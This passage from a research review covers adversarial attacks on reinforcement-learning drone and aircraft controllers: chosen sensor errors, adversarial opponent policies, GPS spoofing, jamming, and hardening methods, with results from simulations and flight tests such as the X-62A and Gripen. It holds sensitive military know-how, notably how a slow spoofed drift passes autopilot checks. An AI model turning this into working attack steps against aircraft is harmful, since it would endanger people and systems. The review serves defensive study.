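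Adding attacks to training backfired. A humanoid policy that trained under attack half the time scored only 234 even without an attack. A second method, which penalised the policy for changing its action when its inputs changed within the allowed error, scored 6,624 without an attack and 6,074 under the most damaging one. A hopper policy trained with the same method still lost about 60% of its reward under attack.

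### Attacks on simulated drones

Two studies from 2026 report attacks on simulated drones. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on policies that had learned to earn rewards while obeying safety limits. In the DroneRun task, the drone had to stay in a corridor and under a speed limit. In the DroneCircle task, it had to stay inside a boundary.

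The attackers used recordings of 20 safe flights and a matching simulator, not the target's network, to build a substitute policy and estimate what counted as unsafe. They chose input errors that worked on the substitute, each at most 0.10 in the input's own units, and applied them to the target. The table gives the average number of steps, out of a possible 300, in which the drone broke a safety limit.

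| Errors in the observations | DroneRun | DroneCircle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Random | 129 | 12 |
| Chosen without access to the network | 66 | 43 |
| Chosen with access to the network | 267 | 69 |

When the attacker had access to the network, chosen errors did far more harm than random ones on both tasks. Without access, the result depended on the task, and on DroneRun random errors did more harm. Doubling the error limit there raised the count for the attack without access from 66 to 256, which exceeded the count for random errors. The figures come from one trained policy per task, and some rows average 20 runs while others average 50.

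Training with random noise gave no protection here against errors chosen by an attacker. Under the attack without access, a DroneRun policy trained with noise broke the limits on 259 steps, compared with 66 for the ordinary policy. The best defence reduced the violations to zero but halved the task reward in undisturbed flight. Reward was also a poor warning sign. On DroneRun, the average reward under attack rose from 829 to 964 as the attackers raised the error limit and violations increased.

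In *Inverting Self-Triggered Control*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) let an attacker choose only when to block a signal. The target was a simplified quadrotor that moves in two dimensions and repeats its last command whenever a new one fails to arrive. The attacker learned its timing by reinforcement learning and crashed the quadrotor in every test run with each of four controllers. Three of the controllers were trained by reinforcement learning and one was conventional, so the weakness was not limited to learned policies.

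Against the conventional controller, the learned attacker needed an average of 0.76 seconds of lost signal to crash the drone. A simpler attacker, which blocked the signal whenever the next step would make the drone less stable, failed in 42% of runs. Blocking the signal continuously for the first 3.2 seconds crashed the drone in 91% of runs. Haroon and colleagues also calculated that, in a linear approximation of the drone, no timing could cause a crash with less than about 0.2 seconds of lost signal.

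The attacker still succeeded every time when it observed only the drone's position or when its observations were very noisy. But the lost signal carried commands from the controller to the motors. A radio jammer could interrupt those commands if a computer on the ground flew the drone, but a drone that runs its policy on board sends them through a wire.

### Opponents that leave the sensors alone

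An opponent can also mislead a policy through its own behaviour. The sensor readings are accurate, but the opponent creates situations that did not occur in the policy's training. Researchers call an opponent that has learned to do this an adversarial policy.

Gleave and colleagues (2020) demonstrated the idea in *Adversarial Policies*, using simulated humanoid robots in two-player contests. They froze a trained victim and used reinforcement learning to train an opponent against it. In one contest, the victim had to run past a blocker. The adversarial blocker often collapsed in a strange posture, and the victim lost its balance without being touched. The victim did much better against this blocker when the researchers hid the blocker's position from it.

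Policies much stronger than these victims can also be exploited. The best programs for the board game Go play far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), adversaries won more than 99% of games against KataGo, a leading Go program, when it played without looking ahead, and more than 97% when it looked far enough ahead to be superhuman. Training the adversaries took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The same adversaries lost to human amateurs, so they had learned to exploit a specific weakness instead of gaining general skill.

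KataGo's main weakness was that it misjudged groups of stones that form a ring until it was too late to save them. Human experts learned to exploit this weakness to beat several superhuman programs. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) then tested three defences.

In the first defence, KataGo's developers had already added examples of the attack to its training. The original adversary stopped winning, but after further training it won 92% of games, using 8% as much computing as the defence. Another adversary learned an unrelated method of attack. In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training the defender for nine rounds. The final defender beat the attackers from earlier rounds, but a new attacker won 81% of games using less than 5% as much computing as the defender. This attacker was less effective when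 the defender searched more deeply. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with another, which had the same weakness.

Go also favours the defender in some respects. The board is fully visible, there is no sensor noise, and an attacker can make only legal moves. A drone's opponent is limited by physics, but it has far more possible manoeuvres. But an attacker in Go can play against the same frozen program as often as it likes and test its response to any position.

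No attack of this kind on an air-combat policy appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026, although several studies show that policies perform poorly against unfamiliar opponents. *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight* (2024) tested a simulated dogfighting policy against eight variants of its training opponent, from 400 random starting situations. The policy still did better than its opponents overall, but its performance fell sharply against some variants. It had learned to exploit the way its training opponent avoided flying too low, which a real opponent may not do.

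A policy can perform worse against an unfamiliar opponent even if that opponent is less skilful. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a pursuer trained against an agile evader was the best at catching it but did worse against less agile ones. The paper attributes this to overfitting, meaning the pursuer had learned its training opponent's habits too closely.

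In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained each new pursuer and evader against a mixture of all earlier opponents, because training against only the latest one can make a policy forget how to handle older ones. The mixture raised average success across the two roles. But it covers only strategies that training has already produced, and the defences in Go fell short for the same reason.

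### How much of this could a distant opponent do?

Most attacks on observations assume that the attacker can inspect the network, read each observation as it arrives, and change every input before the policy uses it. A transmitter several kilometres away can do none of these things. It might affect satellite navigation, radar or the data link, but not the inertial sensors or the individual pixels of a camera image.

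In the linear example, an opponent who can change only three of the 100 inputs by e each shifts the score by 0.3e, less than ordinary noise does. But a spoofer can introduce much larger errors. An error of 100e in one input shifts the score by 10e, as much as chosen errors of e in all 100. A limit meant to keep changes to an image invisible is therefore a poor guide to what an opponent can do by moving a reported position two kilometres. Large errors may be easier to detect, though, if they contradict the drone's other sensors.

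An attacker can also do harm by feeding a drone a false position, without knowing anything about its network. In simulations reported in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025), drones trained with the best existing robust-training method completed only about 20–24% of missions under fixed spoofing.

A transfer attack doesn't require access to the target policy's network, because the attacker chooses the errors using a different policy. Huang and colleagues found that errors chosen for one Atari policy often harmed another, even one trained with a different algorithm, though they did less harm when the attacker knew less about the target. *How Vulnerable Is My Learned Policy?* (2025) found that transferred errors usually did more harm than random ones to policies controlling simulated robot arms.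 Those policies had learned from demonstrations instead of rewards.

The evidence for drones comes from Fan and colleagues' simulations. Their attacks worked about as well with recordings of a different policy for the same task, so an opponent might not need recordings of the drone it wants to attack. But they did not test transfer to a different task or to an aircraft with different dynamics, and their attacks still involved reading and altering every observation.

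The physical test used a small wheeled robot, which left its track in 17 of 19 runs under attack and in none of the five runs with random errors. The attackers altered the numbers that software had extracted from the camera image, rather than trying to fool the camera. The test therefore shows what an intruder in the robot's software could do, but it doesn't show whether a distant transmitter could have the same effect.

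An opponent can also learn by trial and error, without knowing why an attack works. *ASGARD* (2026), a paper on protecting drones' commands, describes earlier work in which attackers learned to disturb a policy's actions without seeing inside the policy. Retraining the policy against the attack made the attack less successful but did not stop it.

Trial and error is difficult in war because each attempt requires an encounter, and the opponent may not see why an attempt succeeded. An opponent who captured a working drone and could run its policy in a simulator would avoid most of this difficulty. If the rest of the fleet used the same weights, the other drones would share any weakness found in the captured one.

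Haroon and colleagues have shown learning by trial against drone controllers, but only in simulation and with many attempts against the exact controller they attacked. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues came closer to a physical demonstration by training pursuers and evaders in simulation against frozen opponents, then testing them on two real 10-centimetre quadrotors in 42 flights, some of them against each other. These flights show that tactics learned by trial in simulation can work on real drones. However, the researchers wanted policies that played well against many opponents and did not set out to find one victim's worst inputs.

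## What do jamming and spoofing do to a learned policy, and does hardening help?

Jamming and spoofing can remove or falsify several of a policy's inputs at once, although a distant opponent cannot set every input. The effect on the drone's actions depends on which signal the opponent disturbs and how the drone's software processes that signal before the policy receives it.

### How interference reaches the policy

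Most policies receive estimates rather than raw satellite or inertial readings. Software, usually a Kalman filter, combines the readings to estimate the drone's position, speed and tilt. Other software then subtracts the estimated position from the destination's coordinates to give the policy a distance and direction. One false signal can therefore corrupt several of the policy's inputs.

If a drone is flying to a point 200 metres north and spoofing shifts its estimated position 20 metres east, the destination appears 20 metres further west than it is. A well-trained policy turns about 6 degrees left and arrives 20 metres west of the right place. An interceptor that gets its target's direction from a camera avoids this error while the target is in view. But if it first has to fly to coordinates from a ground radar, a false position may keep it from getting close enough to find the target.

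Tilt errors take effect faster. If a disturbed gyroscope shifts a hovering quadcopter's tilt reading by 10 degrees, the policy levels the drone according to the reading and leaves it tilted by 10 degrees. The drone then accelerates sideways at about 1.7 metres per second squared. After three seconds, ignoring air resistance, it has moved almost 8 metres and is travelling at 5 metres per second.

| Interference | What the policy receives | Likely effect on its actions |
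|---|---|---|
| Lost data link | No operator commands, and old or missing positions from other drones | It continues with its own sensors and may duplicate or obstruct another drone's work |
| Jammed satellite signal | A position calculated from other sensors, with a growing error | Its path gradually departs from the intended one |
| Spoofed satellite signal | A steady, plausible, false position | It steers accurately to the wrong place |
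| Disturbed inertial sensors | False tilt, rotation or acceleration | It corrects motion that isn't happening and may crash within seconds |
| Disturbed compass | A false heading | It flies off at an angle to its intended course |
| Disturbed camera | Missing obstacles or false motion over the ground | It steers into an obstacle or drifts |
| False reports from other drones | Wrong positions for nearby aircraft | It makes way for an aircraft that isn't there or fails to avoid one that is |

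When jamming removes a reading, the software may substitute an old position or a zero. If the policy never trained with that substitute, nobody knows how it will respond.

### How a slow drift goes unnoticed

Autopilot software compares each new reading with a prediction based on the drone's last estimated position and speed, and ignores the reading if it differs too much. A position that suddenly jumps 30 metres would fail this check. A false position that drifts by 0.5 metres a second is also 30 metres wrong after a minute, but at ten readings a second, each reading adds only 5 centimetres of error, which is less than the ordinary scatter in satellite fixes.

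The check can miss the drift because every accepted reading moves the estimate, and the next prediction starts from there. In simplified form:

new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − prediction)

K is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the software relies on the new reading. If K is 0.1, the difference in brackets rises to 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 metres and stays there. After a minute the estimated position is almost 30 metres wrong, but the difference used in the check is still only 0.5 metres.

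Inertial sensors may not reveal the drift either, because a false position moving at constant speed implies no acceleration once the drift is under way. A drone trying to hover would move half a metre a second in the opposite direction while its estimated position stayed the same. A camera pointed at the ground could show this movement if the software compared the camera's images with the estimated position.

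In *GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV*, Jung, Hong and Yoon (2025) tested how such a drift affected a reinforcement-learning policy. Ten times a second, the simulated drone received a depth image, which gives the distance to whatever is in each part of the view, along with the distance and direction to its destination. The policy then chose a speed and a turn.

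In the main test, the drone started 100 metres from an obstacle, and its destination was 50 metres beyond the obstacle. Without spoofing, the drone avoided the obstacle and reached the destination. When spoofing made its reported position drift gradually, it hit the obstacle, even though its depth images were correct. It also hit the obstacle when the destination was 30 metres to one side.

Jung and colleagues attribute the collisions to a common network design. Several layers reduce the depth image to a set of features, and the distance and direction to the destination are added afterward. Those few numbers can therefore strongly influence the action. Because the same network handles both avoiding obstacles and approaching the destination, a change in the apparent destination can change the action even when an obstacle is close. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not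 compare the policy with one of a different design.

The study shows that a slow drift can cause a collision in simulation, but it presents example flights rather than success rates, so it doesn't show how often this would happen. The researchers first found, in one simulator, that a widely used autopilot accepted a gradual drift. They then applied a similar drift directly to the policy's inputs in another simulator, so they never ran the autopilot and the policy together. A real attacker would also have to track the drone's true position from outside the drone.

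### Teaching a policy to recognise a false sensor

If a policy had information about which sensor was giving false readings, it could rely on the others. That information is unavailable during an attack, but a simulator can supply it during training. *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to train a quadcopter controller in two stages.

In the first stage, a network called the teacher encoder receives the drone's position, speed, tilt and rotation rates, along with details of the attack, including which sensor is giving false readings, how large the error is and how long it lasts. The encoder compresses this into a short summary with a measure of its uncertainty. The policy learns to fly from this summary alone, using proximal policy optimisation, so it never acts directly on a sensor reading.

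In the second stage, a student encoder learns to produce the same summary without the facts of the attack. Its input is the last 200 steps of the drone's sensor-based estimates. Training minimises this sum:

‖l − l*‖² + ‖a(l) − a(l*)‖² + error in naming the attack

Here l is the student's summary, l* is the teacher's, and a(l) and a(l*) are the actions the policy chooses from each. The policy stays unchanged in this stage. In flight, the drone runs only the student encoder and the policy.

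The history of readings matters because a false reading may look normal by itself. If the estimated position moves steadily east while the drone's speed and tilt match a hover, the contradiction appears only over several steps.

Dash and colleagues tested ARMOR in simulation with false readings from five sensors, one at a time. They compared it with adversarial training and with a hybrid system that switches between a learned policy and a conventional controller. A mission succeeded if the drone finished within 5 metres of its goal. The optical-flow sensor in the table measures motion over the ground from a series of images.

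| Sensor with false readings | Hybrid system | Adversarial training | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver | 40% | 82% | 87% |
| Gyroscope | 32% | 78% | 83% |
| Accelerometer | 30% | 80% | 83% |
| Magnetometer (compass) | 62% | 92% | 94% |
| Optical-flow sensor | 46% | 83% | 90% |

Neither ARMOR nor the adversarially trained policy crashed in these tests, while the hybrid system crashed in 15% to 60% of missions. A policy with no encoder and no other protection crashed in every mission in both the satellite and gyroscope tests.

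Dash and colleagues report an average success rate of 88% for ARMOR and 83% for adversarial training, both far better than no protection. They don't state how many flights each percentage is based on. With 100 flights per method, chance alone could easily produce a gap of five percentage points.

The results for satellite spoofing are also hard to reconcile. ARMOR's average position error was only 0.1 metres, and it never crashed, yet 13% of its missions failed to finish within 5 metres of the goal. The paper does not explain these failures.

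ARMOR had a clearer advantage when the satellite error grew slowly, either continuously or in small steps.

| Method | Success | Crashes | Average position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid system | 58.5% | 22.0% | 9.1 m |
| Adversarial training | 63.2% | 18.4% | 7.4 m |
| ARMOR | 80.7% | 0% | 3.2 m |

ARMOR's position error was about 30 times as large as under the ordinary satellite attack. An error of 3.2 metres still counted as a success here, but it would matter to a drone flying between buildings or to an interceptor that has to pass within two metres of its target.

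All the tests used one simulated quadcopter. Dash and colleagues also assumed that attacks were intermittent and came from fixed locations, and no false reading lasted more than a minute. They did not test a drone flying an entire mission with a false position.

### False positions in shared airspace

Small delivery drones can avoid one another by broadcasting their positions, which they calculate from satellite signals. Interference over a city can therefore simultaneously corrupt a drone's estimate of its own position and the positions its neighbours broadcast. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy for this situation.

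The simulated drones flew along fixed routes that crossed at one point and merged at another. Once a second, each drone could speed up by 2.57 metres a second, slow down by the same amount, or hold its speed. Two drones had a near-collision if they came within 100 metres of each other.

At each step, the policy received a false state with probability R and the true state otherwise. This is a version of the state-adversarial decision process in which the opponent acts only some of the time. The false state could be wrong by up to 60 metres in each horizontal direction, 2 metres a second in speed and 5 degrees in heading. Zongo and colleagues based the 60-metre limit on errors that occur when buildings reflect satellite signals. Spoofing can cause much larger errors.

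Adversarial training usually has to search for a damaging false observation at every step, which takes a lot of computing. Zongo and colleagues replaced the search with a formula:

false observation = S − κ × sign(∇V(S))

S is the true state, κ is the limit on each input's error, V(S) is a network's estimate of the future reward from that state, and ∇V(S) is the gradient of that estimate. If the estimate rises as a neighbour's position moves north, the formula places the neighbour 60 metres too far south. Shifting every input in this way lowers the estimate by about the sum of κ × |∂V/∂S| over all inputs.

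The formula is exact if V is linear within the limits. Otherwise, its error is at most (L/2)‖κ‖², where L measures how quickly the gradient can change. The formula is therefore accurate when κ is small, but 60 metres is large in a task where the penalty jumps at a separation of 100 metres. Zongo and colleagues note that this bound fails where their network's gradient changes abruptly, and they give a looser bound there.

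The formula also selects the observation that looks worst, which is not always the most harmful one. A false observation that shows two drones on a collision course has a low estimated value, but it may only make the policy slow down unnecessarily. A spoofer who wanted a collision might instead make a dangerous situation look safe.

To make the policy less sensitive to false observations in general, training penalised any difference between its action probabilities for the true observation and the false one. Zongo and colleagues proved that this limits the loss of expected reward:

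loss ≤ [γR/(1 − γ)] × Qmax × √(2B)

Qmax is the largest possible size of the future reward, and B is the average difference between the two sets of action probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The limit is proportional to R, so it doubles if false observations become twice as common.

With the paper's discount factor of 0.99 and R at 35%, the limit is useful only if B is below about 0.0017. Above that, it allows a loss larger than the full range of possible rewards. At 0.0017, false observations change the action probabilities by no more than about three percentage points on average. The theorem shows what training should reduce, but the paper doesn't report the B that training achieved, so the theorem doesn't establish how safe this policy is.

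The researchers tested both policies in 100 simulated runs at each rate of false observations. Without false observations, the two performed about equally well. The ordinary policy had almost no near-collisions until about 25% of observations were false, and the hardened policy had almost none until about 35%. At 95%, the ordinary policy had about 18 near-collisions per run and the hardened one had about 5.

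Training also penalized the hardened policy for departing from the ordinary policy's actions when the observation was accurate. Without this second penalty, training became unstable, and there were many near-collisions even with accurate observations. With only this second penalty, safety fell sharply when more than about half of the observations were false.

Zongo and colleagues warn that real spoofing persists, whereas in their model each observation has an independent chance of being false. At R = 35%, the chance of ten false observations in a row is about one in 36,000. A wrong speed change that lasts one second displaces a drone by less than 3 metres, and the next observation will probably correct it. Over a minute, the same wrong speed would displace the drone by 154 metres. The researchers expect the hardened policy's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent. They didn't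 compare the hardened policy with one hardened by another method.

### Drone teams that lose contact

Jamming the links between drones removes information without necessarily making any of it false. *UC-PSRO* (Jiang, 2026) simulated a team of 25 drones trying to reach a defended target. The defenders had fixed air defences, mobile interceptors and jammers that cut all links within a certain radius. Each remaining link could also fail at random at every step.

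Jiang, who works at the company Appsofa, compared an ordinary learned policy with one trained with progressively more failed links. A third controller used hand-written rules that steered each drone towards the target and away from threats and teammates. The table shows the average mission success rate.

| Share of links that failed | Hand-written rules | Ordinary training | Training with failed links |
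|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 27% | 35% |
| 25% | 100% | 23% | 40% |
| 50% | 100% | 28% | 50% |
| 75% | 100% | 35% | 62% |

Oddly, the policy trained with failed links did better as more links failed, possibly because its training ended at the highest failure rate, so its latest practice was with little communication. But the trend is uncertain, because the standard deviation across only five training seeds was about 30 percentage points. The hand-written rules scored perfectly, which shows that the mission required little communication and that neither learned policy had mastered the mission.

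Random link failures may have isolated few drones anyway. In Jiang's simulation, drones could pass information through any number of teammates. If all 25 drones were in range of one another and 75% of the links failed, each would still have six working links on average, and only about one in 1,000 would have none at a given step.

Another approach is to predict the messages that drones miss. In *Latent Semantic State Estimation for Reliable Swarming of UAVs under Intermittent Connectivity*, Karakasis and Saad (2026) designed a policy for drones that map an area together. Each drone keeps a compressed memory of its observations and past messages. When a drone loses contact with all its neighbours, a neural network uses this memory to predict the combined message the drone would have received from them.

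The drone uses the prediction to choose its next move but not to update its map, so a wrong guess about a teammate's progress can't add a false obstacle to the map. Karakasis and Saad report that, across a wide range of simulated link failures, the team performed almost as well as one with perfect communication. The prediction would probably be less reliable if a teammate changed its behaviour during the blackout, for example because an enemy had shot it down.

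A drone can also keep following its previous plan when messages fail to arrive, as four simulated agents did in *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance* (2026). The agents planned several steps ahead, and their performance declined gradually as more messages went missing, even though their policy had never trained with missing messages. In one example where no messages arrived during 95% of the steps, only one of the four agents completed its task.

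*AC-MASAC* (2026) reports a similar gradual decline for a simulated drone formation. The drones kept their positions less precisely as they lost more messages, but they did not collide or scatter.

Most of these tests used random or intermittent losses, but jamming may not follow that pattern. Suppose a drone sends ten messages a second and each has an independent 75% chance of failing. The chance that none gets through for five seconds is less than one in a million. A jammer that blocks the link for five seconds causes that same gap, and the other drone may have turned or stopped in the meantime.

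Reinforcement learning can also protect the radio link itself. In *Coordinated Anti-Jamming Resilience in Swarm Networks via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Abolhassani, Erpek and colleagues (2025) trained simulated team members to coordinate their radio channels and transmission power while a jammer reacted to them. The learned policy came close to the best possible performance, which the researchers calculated by assuming full knowledge of the jammer. Such a policy could keep messages flowing for longer, but the flight policy would still need a way to act when they stopped.

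### What hardening transfers to, and what it costs

A defender can train a policy only against attacks that someone has thought of and simulated. To see whether this training helps against other attacks, Dash and colleagues trained policies with false readings from one sensor and tested them with false readings from others.

| Sensor attacked in training | Sensors attacked in the test | Adversarial training: success / crashes | ARMOR: success / crashes |
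|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite receiver | Gyroscope | 0% / 60% | 60% / 0% |
| Satellite receiver | Gyroscope and accelerometer | 0% / 75% | 50% / 10% |
| Gyroscope | Satellite receiver | 5% / 70% | 70% / 5% |
| Gyroscope | Satellite receiver and accelerometer | 5% / 80% | 55% / 8% |

Adversarial training barely helped against attacks other than the one it was built for. ARMOR transferred much better, but its success rate still fell from 83% to 60% for attacks on the gyroscope and from 87% to 70% for attacks on the satellite receiver. Attacks on two sensors lowered it further, probably because fewer good readings were left to compare.

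Panda and colleagues tested a larger change. They trained a simulated drone to avoid moving obstacles, using false observations computed from the network's gradient. They then tested it with spoofed satellite navigation signals, which were not part of its training.

They began with a policy trained to withstand disturbed actions, then increased the strength of the false observations in small steps. At each step, they adjusted the network that estimates future reward. They used its temporal-difference error, the amount by which one prediction disagrees with the next reward and prediction:

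error = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward, Q is the predicted future reward, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The adjustment kept the distribution of these errors close to that of the previous step. Panda and colleagues reasoned that attacks that disturb the observations differently can still have similar effects on these predictions.

Under a constant position error, the resulting policy reached its destination in about 99–100% of missions. An unhardened policy did worse, but it still did better than policies trained with any of the four existing hardening methods in the comparison, three of which produced policies that almost never reached the destination. Hardening a policy against the wrong disturbance can therefore make it perform worse than not hardening it.

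A flight in this test counted as a success if the drone arrived within 500 steps, even if it didn't avoid every obstacle. In a second test, spoofing gradually shifted the drone's reported position away from the nearest obstacle, so the obstacle seemed further away than it was. With most of the policies, the drone still arrived. The curriculum-trained policy took up to 22% fewer steps than the best existing hardened one, which made its flights more efficient but not necessarily safer.

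The training data contained no spoofing, but the choice of the final policy may still have favoured a version that handled it well. Panda and colleagues chose among three versions by how well each avoided conflicts with obstacles, and the comparison that supports their choice took place under spoofing.

Panda and colleagues also proved that performance loss under a new attack is limited if the attack produces prediction errors similar to those in the last stage of training. Engineers can check this condition only after they have data from the new attack, so they cannot use the theorem to certify a policy against an unknown attack.

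Hardening had little effect on performance in undisturbed flight in two of these studies. ARMOR earned about the same reward as an unprotected policy, and Zongo and colleagues' hardened policy was about as safe as the ordinary one. Training with lidar noise, however, lowered the maze robot's success rate in clean conditions by 15 percentage points. ARMOR may avoid this trade-off because its encoder can distinguish an attack from normal flight, so the policy doesn't have to be cautious all the time.

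Training time varied more. ARMOR needed about 600,000 simulated steps under attack, half as many as adversarial training. After training the initial policy, Panda and colleagues needed 2.35 hours of extra training on one desktop computer. With a fixed amount of training, success in Jiang's simulation fell to about 1% or less when mission priorities could change and the opponent also learned. The learning opponent did not make the team measurably harder to exploit.

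Hardening takes more work when an opponent changes its methods, because engineers then have to model the new attack and retrain the policy. Retraining can also change how the drone acts when nobody is interfering with it, so they would need to repeat the tests of ordinary flight as well as those under attack.

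## What have flight tests and combat shown?

Nearly all the measurements of jamming, spoofing and hardening come from simulators. Reinforcement-learning policies have flown real aircraft, but test teams often gave them accurate information about the opponent, and no public flight test of such a policy appears to have included jamming or spoofing. The combat reports describe other drones, and their makers have not said that they used reinforcement learning to produce the software.

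### The X-62A against a real F-16

DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the X-62A made 21 test flights for DARPA's dogfighting programme between December 2022 and September 2023. On the first flights, the agents fought simulated opponents with simulated weapons, from varying starting conditions. DARPA said the results differed in some ways from the simulations but did not say how.

The first dogfight against a crewed F-16 followed in September 2023. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the agents built up gradually from defensive manoeuvres to nose-to-nose attacks. The two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, which is little more than a second apart if that was their closing speed. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights.

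Engineers retrained the AI every day, updating it overnight and flying it the next morning, according to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. The Air Force Research Laboratory credits this pace to the aircraft's built-in safety trip system, which let the team fly a new agent within hours without raising new airworthiness questions. Over the 21 flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software.

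This is a good way to improve an agent quickly, but the 21 flights tested a series of policies from several developers rather than one policy repeatedly. Since retraining can noticeably change a policy's actions, a successful flight one day is weak evidence about the version flown the next. The absence of emergencies also reflects the whole setup, including the safety pilots and the trip system.

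The X-62A flights did not test whether an agent could find its opponent. In *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Search, a US Air Force test pilot, explains that the agent received the opponent's data directly instead of working it out from sensors. The data might amount to fewer than 100 numbers, whereas real sensors could deliver megabits every second. Search adds that the flights did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents.

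In combat, according to Search, a radar warning receiver can report threats that aren't there, a radar can give ambiguous ranges and speeds, and an infrared camera can lose an aircraft against a low-contrast sky. Without GPS, a fighter's inertial navigation may drift by 0.8 nautical miles an hour (about 25 metres a minute) or more. An agent that is given its opponent's exact position gets no practice in handling these errors.

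DARPA and the Air Force began flying F-16s under AI control in 2026. These flights could fill part of the gap, because the programme plans to draw the agent's observations from the aircraft's operational sensors. A pilot can switch between human and AI control. DARPA's announcement (2026) gives no results, and programme manager James Valpiani said that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform and whether people can trust it in modern warfare.

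The X-62A has also flown with a safety filter, a program that alters any command that would take the aircraft past a set limit. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports that the filter passed all 14 test points in September 2024, when pilots deliberately pushed against the limits. The flights showed that the filter can restrain forceful commands on a real fighter, but a human pilot was in the loop throughout, so they didn't test how a learned policy would behave with the filter correcting it.

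### The Gripen E without its command data

Centaur, Helsing's air-combat agent, flew under harder information conditions because it took readings from the Gripen E's own sensors. It fought at long range, where pilots usually fire before they can see each other. A crewed Gripen D played the opponent, and a surveillance aircraft gave both sides targeting data and command-and-control support, according to The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025). The weapons were simulated, and the safety pilot could take back control at any time.

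Saab, which makes the jet, and Helsing trained Centaur on Gripen simulation data and went from planning to flight in about six months. Across the flights, they varied the starting distance, the speeds and the angle between the aircraft. In some runs, they disabled the command-and-control data to test the agent's robustness.

Jamming a data link could cause a similar loss, so these runs are the closest that a known reinforcement-learning policy has publicly come to a test under electronic warfare. But switching off a data feed removes the data completely and doesn't affect the other sensors. A real jammer might also degrade the radar or make the link fail intermittently, and a spoofer could supply false tracks. Neither Helsing nor The War Zone gives scores with and without the data, so it is unclear how much Centaur depended on it.

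Accounts of the tests differ on basic facts. Felstead (2025), in *Saab achieves a first, flying a Gripen E with Helsing’s Centaur AI*, dates all three flights to 28 May 2025, while Helsing gives 28 May and 3 June. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* reports that the companies conducted the first two "via a simulator" and only the third against a real Gripen D. This may mean that the first two flights used a simulated opponent, which would fit the other accounts. Together, the accounts confirm only one flight in which Centaur faced a human pilot in the air.

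### Sandia's drones in a motion-capture room

In Sandia's game of tag, described earlier, the learned policy worked at the navigation layer. It chose the evaders' paths, and a separate program flew the drones along them.

Before the flights, the engineers studied the small commercial drones more closely and improved their simulation to match. The flights were safe because each drone weighed less than a chocolate bar, so a collision or fall would do little more than break a piece of plastic.

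An infrared motion-capture system tracked the drones precisely, so the flights did not test the policy against the position errors a drone would have outdoors. Sandia National Laboratories does not mention jamming or say how many games the evaders won.

### A learned interceptor against real targets

A Dutch flight test provides much more detail, including failures. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) describes a small propeller aircraft with a 1.7-metre wingspan and one camera in its nose. Recognition software drew a box around the target in each image, and a Kalman filter used the boxes to estimate the target's position and speed. The policy used this estimate and the aircraft's own readings to set the throttle and control surfaces directly, fifty times a second.

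The researchers trained the policy with proximal policy optimisation and simulated several kinds of camera error. The box could jitter at random or stay wrong for about a second, detections arrived late, and the target could disappear for a while. They also varied the simulated aircraft's properties by up to 30%. They trained more than 120 policies but report in detail only on the one that succeeded in real flight, so the results don't show how a policy from a typical training run would perform.

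The team had to fix two mismatches between simulation and flight. In early flights, the policy received the aircraft's readings 10 to 20 times a second, but it had trained with 40 to 50. An earlier design also received the time since the start of the engagement. That time stayed short in simulation, but in flight the controller ran continuously while an operator switched its control of the aircraft on and off, so the time soon exceeded any value from training. The policy behaved unpredictably until the team removed this input.

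The team first used virtual targets to separate recognition errors from control errors. Software calculated where a target at chosen coordinates would appear in the camera image and sent the corresponding box to the filter. The aircraft then chased the virtual target without detection failures or the risk of a collision.

| Target | Attempts | Interceptions | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual, stationary | 6 | 5 | Turned away about 70 m from the target once |
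| Virtual, moving | 8 | 4 | Missed twice, by 5.6 m and 7.3 m; turned away twice |
| Real aircraft | 6 | 3 | Chased the wrong object once; two other failures |

In two of the five successes against the stationary target, the pilot switched the policy off just before the aircraft reached the target. Onboard video showed the aircraft then passing through the target without further input from the pilot.

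Success against the real aircraft is harder to judge. Its pilot took evasive action, and both pilots steered away at the last moment to prevent a collision. The target's flight log failed 17 seconds after launch, so the researchers could not calculate the closest distance from recorded positions. They estimated distances of 3.3, 6.0 and 8.1 metres from the target's apparent size in video images. The interceptor's filter gave 3, 4 and 6 metres.

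For the moving virtual target, an interception meant passing within 3 metres, and none of the three distances estimated from images is that short. The aircraft probably came closer than the images show, especially the two times the interceptor flew underneath, and the pilots were trying not to hit. The three flights are good evidence that the policy can chase a manoeuvring aircraft to within a few metres, but they don't establish a hit rate.

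### What went wrong in the interceptor's flights

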